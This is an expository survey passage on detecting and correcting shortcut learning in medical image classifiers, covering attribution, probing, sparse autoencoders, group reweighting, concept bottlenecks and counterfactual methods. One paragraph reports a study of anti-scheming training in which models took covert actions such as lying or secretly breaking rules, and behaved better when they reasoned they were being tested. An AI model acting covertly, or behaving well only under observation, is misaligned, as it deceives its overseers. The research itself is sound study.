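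OSCAR, the method introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, doesn't require anyone to see the cue. To find out whether a model for effusion uses the patient's sex, it works as follows:

1. Train one network to predict sex. Train another to detect effusion, using data in which effusion is about equally common in men and women. The third network is the model under test.
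2. Compute an attribution map for every test image and each network, divide the maps into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and average the attribution in each region.
3. Rank the regions within each image, then take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking for each network.
4. Correlate the rankings. If the tested model uses sex, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts sex.

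Some resemblance is likely anyway, because all three networks look at chests. A partial correlation removes the part that the balanced network can account for. If T is the tested model, S the network that predicts sex and B the balanced network, it is

(r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √( (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²) )

With r_TS = 0.6, r_TB = 0.7 and r_SB = 0.5, the result is 0.25 / 0.62 = 0.40. If r_TS were 0.35, the result would be zero.

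The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour in CelebA, effusion on chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. They report that the correlations were stable when they retrained the networks, changed with how strongly the attribute was linked to the label, and distinguished cues in one place from cues spread over the image.

The correlations still show only that two networks attend to the same regions. Fluid often collects at the bottom of the lungs, where breast tissue also appears on an X-ray, so the maps might highlight that area both for a model that detects effusion from the fluid itself and for a network that predicts sex. The method also needs a record of each patient's sex, and any faults in the maps make its results less reliable.

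An intervention in the same paper provides better evidence of dependence. Weakening the regions that OSCAR identified, without retraining the model, reduced the performance gap between groups. Weakening other regions of the same size would show whether the choice of region mattered.

### Information that the output may ignore

Other methods examine the layers between input and output. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a drain is present, from the numbers in one layer. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, z₁ for signs of a collapsed lung and z₂ for a drain, and the final score is z₁. A probe can detect drains perfectly from z₂, even though changing z₂ never changes the score.

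A large network can retain information about a feature that hardly affects its answers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image network on birds whose type always matched the background. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. When they added a penalty on the background's influence on the network's answer, worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. With three of the penalties, a detector built before the penalised training could still recognise the background almost perfectly.

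A probe can also miss information that is present. In a related experiment, the researchers altered one layer so that its average activations were the same for land and water. A newly trained linear probe then recognised the background with an AUC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could recognise the background again two layers later.

Concept activation vectors go a step further and measure whether the output responds to a concept. The method, known as TCAV, has four steps:

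1. Collect images that show the concept, such as a drain, and images that don't.
2. Record a layer's activations z for all of them and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the images with drains.
3. For each image of a class, such as pneumothorax, calculate how the class score S changes with a small step in that direction. This is ∇S(z) · v.
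4. Report the share of images for which the result is positive.

In the example above, the gradient is (1, 0) and the drain direction is (0, 1). Their product is zero, which is correct because the score does not depend on drains. But if most of the images with drains also show a collapsed lung, the classifier may learn v = (0.6, 0.8). The product is then 0.6 for every image, so the concept score is 100% even though the model does not use drains.

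Fel and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on X-rays by using 150 images from each combination of drain and pneumothorax. They also replaced the classifier with a simpler calculation, subtracting the average activation for images without a drain from the average for images with one. In their bird experiments, penalising a direction found this way gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a direction found by a probe. The direction that best detects a concept may therefore differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

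In the 2022 experiments with planted cues, concept scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and gave no false alarms for clean models. The scores were less reliable at detecting the blurred background. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, the scores did not distinguish the faulty models from the clean ones. A user therefore has to think of the cue and find examples of it before concept scores can detect it.

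Step 3 covers only very small changes. A stronger test is to replace an image's value along v with the value from another patient who has the same diagnosis. If the score changes, the output depends on that direction. Researchers would still need to edit the drain in the X-ray itself to check that the direction represents only drains.

### How early a network reaches its answer

Many shortcuts are simpler than the intended feature, so a network might detect them in its early layers. To measure this, researchers put a simple classifier on each layer. The prediction depth of an image is the first layer from which every classifier's output matches the network's final output. If the classifiers on a ten-layer network output "healthy", "diseased", "healthy" and then "diseased" from the fourth layer onwards, the prediction depth is 4.

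In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes their design. They trained one network on ordinary images and another on images in which a planted cue, such as a small red square or a faint curved line, always appeared with one class. They then ran both networks on the same test images, with the cue in half the images of each class, and tested whether the average prediction depth differed.

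Boland and colleagues report that the method could identify the layers in which a shortcut appeared, for several cues and types of network. A cue's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the network relied on it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) makes a similar comparison on chest X-rays, using the network's confidence at each layer. It suggests that a cue spread over the whole image, unlike a cue in one place, consists of low-level features that the network recognises easily.

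An early answer shows that a case was easy for the network, but a large pneumothorax may be easy to detect without a shortcut. The comparison also needs a network trained without the shortcut, which a hospital usually doesn't have. According to the 2024 survey, Boland and colleagues had tested the method only on planted cues, so its value for natural cues, such as differences between hospitals, remained unknown.

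Removing or adding the cue would show whether the model's answer depends on it. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) checks such edits by training classifiers on three datasets with increasingly strong links between cue and label. If the edit changes the classifiers' confidence more as the link gets stronger, the change probably comes from the learned shortcut rather than from flaws in the edit.

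### Sparse autoencoders

Because a network's internal features overlap, a single number inside it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations z from a much longer list of features, of which only a few may be active at once:

z ≈ Σₖ aₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, and aₖ is how strongly that feature is active; aₖ is zero for most features. People or language models then examine the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what those images have in common.

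Fel and colleagues used this method to search, with little human guidance, for shortcuts in pneumothorax detection. They trained a linear classifier on activations from RAD-DINO, a large X-ray network whose parameters they left unchanged. The training set contained 576 X-rays with both pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither. Their autoencoder turned each set of 768 activations into 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes.

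The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10, without seeing any drain labels. When prompted to judge whether each feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, it gave 24 features a score of at least 8. When prompted more generally to judge whether each feature was a spurious cue, it gave 38 features a score of at least 8. These included features for drains, heart-monitor leads, text burned into the top of the image and black strips at its edge. The general prompt mentioned medical equipment, so it gave the model some hint of what to look for.

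A check against drain labels from another program supports these judgments. From each set of chosen features, the researchers derived eight directions in the network's activations. Together, the eight captured 98% of the length of the direction they had calculated from the drain labels, while eight random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space would capture only about 10%.

This is still evidence about what the network represents. Every drain feature separates the two classes in this training set, whether or not the classifier uses it, and the language model assessed the features' meaning without testing their effect on the classifier. Evidence that the classifier depended on the chosen directions came from retraining it with a penalty on using them. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training. With the penalty, it matched or exceeded in several versions the 56.0% that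 the same classifier reached with balanced training data.

The improvement over ordinary training is good evidence that the classifier had relied on something in those directions. The evidence for an improvement over balanced training is weaker, because each test group had only 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The eight directions also mixed several cues, so the result doesn't show how much the drain, the monitor leads and the text each contributed.

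Removing one feature at a time would show which ones the classifier uses. If feature k has activation aₖ and direction dₖ, subtracting aₖdₖ from the activations lowers a linear classifier's score by aₖ(w · dₖ), where w contains the classifier's weights. For example, if a drain feature has aₖ = 2 and w · dₖ = 0.4, removing it lowers the pneumothorax score by 0.8. If w · dₖ is zero, the classifier doesn't use the feature, however clearly it marks drains. But a language model can only flag features that it can describe, so it might give a low score to a pattern like the one that reveals a patient's race, even if the classifier depended on it.

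## What can be added to the labels to teach the intended rule?

At the clinic with the rulers, sixteen rules fitted every label, and four more photographs would have excluded all but the intended one. A hospital may have no such cases to add, but its experts can provide more information about the cases it has. They can mark where the evidence lies, record which images contain a suspected cue, name the findings behind a diagnosis, judge altered images or write the rule down. These additions exclude different wrong rules and take different amounts of expert time. Developers can deal with some cues without this information, either by removing them, as with calipers on ultrasound images, or by cropping images at random to break the link between cue and label.

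### Where the evidence is

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an expert to mark the parts of an input that should not matter. Let A_d be 1 if pixel d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let pₖ be the model's probability for class k. Apart from a standard penalty on large parameters, the loss for one image is

−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ )²

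The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that grows when a slight change to a marked pixel would change the model's probabilities. In the two-weight ruler example, marking the ruler as irrelevant adds a penalty of λw₂²(1 − 2p)², where p is the probability of "malignant". For a confident model this is close to λw₂², so training can now lower the loss by shrinking the ruler's weight and using the border.

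Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Marking the patches as irrelevant restored nearly all the accuracy that the network had lost by relying on them.

Marking can take little work, since one box may do for every image if the cue always appears in the same corner. But the marks exclude only rules that use the marked region. They would miss a drain that crosses the lung, because a radiologist would leave the pixels around it unmarked, and they can't cover sharpness, which has no region to mark. The penalty also nearly vanishes where the score has levelled off, even if the model depends on the cue.

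A segmentation mask shows where the disease is. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab et al., 2022) compared networks trained to detect pneumothorax from labels that located it with varying precision. Networks trained with locations relied less on chest drains than networks trained with one yes-or-no answer per X-ray. A yes-or-no label applies to the whole image, including the drain, while a mask marks the parts of the drain outside the pneumothorax as background. Outlining every case takes far longer than ticking a box, so the paper describes a trade-off between robustness and the cost of labelling.

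Masks may help little if the network can learn them separately from the diagnosis. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify images and outline lesions at the same time. This type of network divides an image into patches and combines information from them into one summary. The researchers then found the patch whose features most resembled the summary and checked whether it lay inside a box around the lesion. The table shows how often it did.

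| Network | Breast ultrasound | Skin lesions | Pneumothorax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, class labels only | 7.1% | 39.3% | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Transformer, class labels and masks | 12.8% | 26.8% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Transformer pretrained on medical images and text | 38.5% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-50, class labels only | 69.0% | 95.4% | 41.0% | 68.5% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that masks steer the network towards lesions, but the average hit rate hardly changed. Masks helped on pneumothorax, where the diseased area is smallest. On skin lesions the hit rate fell, even though the same network outlined the lesions with a Dice coefficient of 0.934. A network can evidently learn where a lesion is without basing its summary of the image on the lesion.

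The pretrained transformer did better, but it had already learned from a large collection of other images, so the result doesn't show that text is more useful for training than masks. ResNet-50 scored higher than all the transformers without any extra information. The measure also compares features rather than testing what the diagnosis depends on, so these figures are weaker evidence than a comparison of cases with and without drains.

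One way to tie the diagnosis to the mask is to compute the diagnosis from the predicted mask, for instance by calling an X-ray positive if the outlined area is large enough. A drain could still affect the diagnosis, but only by changing the outline, as calipers did in ultrasound images.

### Which cases contain the cue

If experts suspect a particular cue, they can record whether each case contains it. Together with the diagnosis, this gives every case a group label. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, uses these labels to minimise the average loss of the worst group instead of the average over all cases:

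min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The sum covers the n_g cases in group g. In practice, the program gives each group a weight. After each batch, it multiplies each weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose η = 0.5 and two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2. Their weights become 0.28 and 0.72, so the group with the higher loss counts for more in the next step.

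This stops working once a large network has memorised the few cases in the rare group, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stop training early or strongly penalise large parameters. They can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of cases in the group. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 cases and 0.05 for a group of 392, so training still prioritises the small group.

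Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs group labels for fewer cases:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Put together a smaller set with equally many cases from every group, preferably cases that the network hasn't seen.
3. Freeze every layer except the last.
4. Retrain the last layer on the balanced set.

The method assumes that the network has learned to detect the core feature but gives it too little weight. In the ruler example, retraining on a balanced set would move the border's weight from 0.1 towards 1 and the ruler's from 0.3 towards 0. But if the earlier layers never learned to detect borders, retraining the last layer can't help. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight cases, the balanced set has 32.

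Developers can use the same labels to find the direction v in a layer's activations that represents the cue, as in the concept activation vectors described earlier. One method, P-ClArC, removes each case's component along v and puts a constant in its place. Another, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with an added penalty,

λ( ∇S(z) · v )²

where S is the score and z the layer's activations. This resembles the loss of Ross and colleagues, but it penalises a direction in the network's features instead of marked pixels, so it can also cover a cue that has no fixed place in the image. To avoid removing signs of the disease along with the cue, developers usually calculate v from cases with the same diagnosis.

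All these methods target only the cue that someone recorded. A dataset with equal numbers of drains among sick and healthy patients may still have heart-monitor leads mostly on the sick ones.

### The findings behind the diagnosis

Experts can also label the findings that lead them to a diagnosis, such as dots or streaks in a mole. A concept bottleneck model is trained on these labels and works in two stages. It first estimates the probability that each finding, or concept, is present, then computes the diagnosis from those probabilities alone. If the model gets a concept wrong, a doctor can correct it and the model recomputes the diagnosis.

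In principle, this excludes every rule based on a feature missing from the list. It doesn't exclude wrong combinations of listed features, such as the soybean rule for purple seed stain that left out the colour of the seeds. It also takes a lot of work, because experts have to answer every question about every image. SkinCon, one of the most used collections listed in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), has 48 concepts for 3,230 images of skin, which requires about 155,000 answers.

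A bottleneck can also let other information through, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the detector for an irregular border outputs 0.95 when a ruler is in view and 0.80 when it isn't. Both scores indicate an irregular border, but the second model can use the difference to detect whether a ruler is in view.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured such failures on a task whose rule they had written themselves. The models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two types by body features such as foot shape. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table shows a concept bottleneck model's accuracy before and after the researchers replaced its concept estimates with the true values.

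| Concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those that annotators would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with labels from an image–text model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the right concepts, giving the model their true values made it more accurate than the ordinary network. Corrections by a simulated expert, who was right about each concept 80% of the time, raised its accuracy only to 86.0%. The second list lacked four of the ten foot shapes because they didn't occur in the sample. Corrections couldn't add them, so even with every listed concept corrected, the model using that list was right on 77% of robots with one of the missing shapes, compared with 92% of the others.

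In the last two rows, true information made the models less accurate. To find out why, the researchers replaced each probability with the model's yes-or-no answer, which keeps its answer on every concept but discards the exact probability. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on leakage. A hospital could run the same test on its own model without new labels.

Named concepts can also teach a rule that is hard to infer from final answers. For a second task, Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 completed Sudoku boards, and models had to check whether a board was valid. The concepts were the 27 rows, columns and blocks. Each model could decline to answer when its confidence was low, so that its remaining answers would be 99% accurate. The concept model could answer for 79.8% of boards and the ordinary network for 2.6%.

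Unlike most diagnoses, however, validity is an exact combination of the 27 concepts. Small errors also add up across so many concepts. Making the digits harder to read lowered each detector's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half.

### Judgments of altered cases

Instead of listing cues or concepts in advance, experts can react to changes that affect the model's answer. Bender and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

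1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, and train an image generator on the same images.
2. Use the generator to alter each image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
3. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, which class the altered image shows.
4. If the teacher thinks the class hasn't changed, add the altered image to the training data with its original label. Otherwise discard it.
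5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

At the clinic with the rulers, the generator might erase the ruler beside a malignant lesion. The classifier would switch to "benign", but a dermatologist would see the same irregular border and answer "malignant". The generator might also add a ruler beside a benign lesion. The clinic had no photographs of either kind, so the method can work even when the training data contain no conflicting cases. Group DRO and DFR can't be used with such data because they need examples from every group.

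The method can exclude a rule based on any cue that the generator can alter, provided the teacher can tell that the class is still the same. The teacher can't tell this when the cue is a pattern that nobody can interpret. For example, if a slight change to tissue under the microscope reverses the classifier's answer, a pathologist may be unable to say whether the altered tissue is cancerous. The expert also has to make many judgments, since four altered versions of each of 1,000 images require 4,000 of them.

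### The rule in writing

Experts who can state part of their rule can write it as labelling functions, short programs that each give a case a label or abstain. For example, a function might label a scan "pneumothorax" if the radiologist's report contains that word without "no" before it. Ratner and colleagues' *Snorkel* (2017) estimates how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree, much as STAPLE does with experts, and combines their votes into soft labels. In a user study, specialists built models 2.8 times as fast by writing functions as by labelling by hand, and these models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

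However, the final model is trained only on the labelled cases, not on the functions, so it still has to infer the rule, and even correct labels fit the same wrong rules as before. Functions can also add a shortcut, because their mistakes follow a pattern. If one function treats every mention of a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax, it will mislabel recovered patients whose drains are still in place, and the model will learn to make the same mistake.

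Language models can learn from the text of a rule more directly. Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, trained OpenAI's reasoning models on written safety policies:

1. A model receives a user's request together with the relevant policy. It writes out its reasoning, with reference to the policy, and then an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the researchers keep the best.
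3. They train the model on the saved reasoning and answers but leave the policy out of the request, so the model has to learn what the policy contains.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a scoring model with access to the policy rewards answers that comply with it.

No person has to label the answers. A model that learns only from acceptable and unacceptable answers has to infer what separates them, while a written policy can settle cases that no example covers. Guan and colleagues report that the trained models resisted more attempts to get round their safeguards, refused fewer harmless requests, and did better in situations unlike those in training. But the policy doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended rule, because training still rewards particular answers and the scoring model can also misapply the policy.

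Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained models on written principles that prohibit covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule. In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. However, the trained models also reasoned more often that someone was testing them, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. Signs of a test may therefore have become a spurious feature, and part of the improvement could disappear when a model sees no such signs.

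The written rule can also be wrong, like some of the pathologists' rules for soybeans. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with the robots by requiring that knees never count against one of the two types. An expert might plausibly make this mistake, but in the true rule knees did count against that type. The model's accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so a routine check would not have revealed the mistake. But correcting all the concepts improved accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points instead of about 8, because the model no longer used knees, the concept that most often needed correction.

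### Five methods with eight examples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of these methods when cases that conflict with the cue are very scarce. They used five image tasks:

- **Squares.** Is a small square dark or bright? The cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling.** Is a celebrity smiling? The cue is how opaque an added watermark is.
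- **Blond.** Is a celebrity blond? The cue is gender.
- **Tissue.** Does tissue under the microscope contain breast cancer? The cue is the colour typical of each of two hospitals.
- **Follicles.** Is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? The cue is its size.

For the first four tasks, they made two versions with 800 training images and 200 validation images each. In the "two-sided" version, 98% of the images in each class had that class's usual cue. In the "one-sided" version, this was true of only one class, and the other was split evenly. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle images already contained a natural correlation, and their smallest group had 93 training images.

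Every method started from the same ordinarily trained ResNet-18. The table shows the average of the four group accuracies, in per cent. For these results, the methods that need group labels received correct ones. The last row is the mean of the nine results above it.

| Task | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
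| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tissue, two-sided | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
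| Follicles, original data | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

The three methods on the right, which come from research on explaining models, generally did better than the other two. CFKD was the most consistent, with the best result in six cases and the second best in two. But on one-sided tissue it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the reason for the drop, partly because they couldn't tell whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

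Bender also led the development of CFKD, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study's design also favoured CFKD in some respects. It used a network trained on a balanced version of the data as the teacher, in place of a person, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. A pathologist might judge altered images better or worse than that network did.

DFR's balanced set contained no images that were new to the network, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using new ones. In most cases the network had already memorised the 32 images in the set, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. DFR did much better on follicles, where its balanced set had 372 images. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that was already trained.

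The comparison among the four methods that use group labels is fairer, because they all received the same information. RR-ClArC and P-ClArC scored higher on average than Group DRO and DFR, but DFR scored highest of the four on one-sided tissue and follicles.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

All the methods have settings to choose, and developers normally keep the version that does best on validation images. If a rare group has two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. If a developer tries 100 settings and each produces a model that is right on 30% of the rare group, on average nine of those models will classify both validation images correctly by luck.

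Delzer and Bender found that the model with the best validation score was often not the best on the test. This happened with the choice of layer for P-ClArC on the one-sided blond task. On follicles, the selected P-ClArC model reached 76.6%, while a model that differed only in how it calculated the direction v would have reached 81.1%. The problem was worst for methods with many settings, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one scores well in validation by chance. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to adjust, which may be why Group DRO's gains were steadier.

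Group labels may also be missing or wrong. Using SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, the researchers got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and they had to draw the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked. For the two-sided smiling task, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on follicles, lower than the uncorrected network's 72.5%. A radiologist who records drains directly would probably produce much better labels, but would have to look at every image.

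### When rebalancing is enough

The advantage of specialised methods can nearly disappear when the rare groups are larger. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) trained networks to detect effusion on chest X-rays from CheXpert. In 95% of the training images, patients with effusion were men and patients without it were women. It then tested the networks on images with this link reversed.

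Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups until all groups are equally common, raised it to 0.84. The best specialised methods reached 0.85. One of these combined rebalancing with a penalty on statistical dependence between the features used to predict effusion and those used to predict sex. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the effusion features 67% of the time. Adding the penalty lowered this to 54% but made almost no difference to the diagnosis.

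The penalty helped more on retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial noise pattern. The AUC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with rebalancing and the penalty, though the rebalanced networks varied a lot between training runs. On handwritten digits, where the cue was line thickness, no method helped substantially unless the cue matched the label in more than 85% of training images.

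The X-ray study used about 100,000 images, so its rare groups presumably contained far more than eight images each. This probably explains much of the contrast with Delzer and Bender's results. Repeating eight images a hundred times gives a network nothing new to learn from, while CFKD creates new images. With hundreds or thousands of conflicting cases, ordinary training on rebalanced data may be enough for a hospital.

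Ordinary training has also done well against methods designed to make networks work in new settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested many such methods with the same tuning effort on several datasets, including tasks such as recognising sketches after training on photographs. None beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among the models it produces. A hospital with very few X-rays of untreated pneumothorax would therefore have to decide how many to keep out of training for choosing a model.
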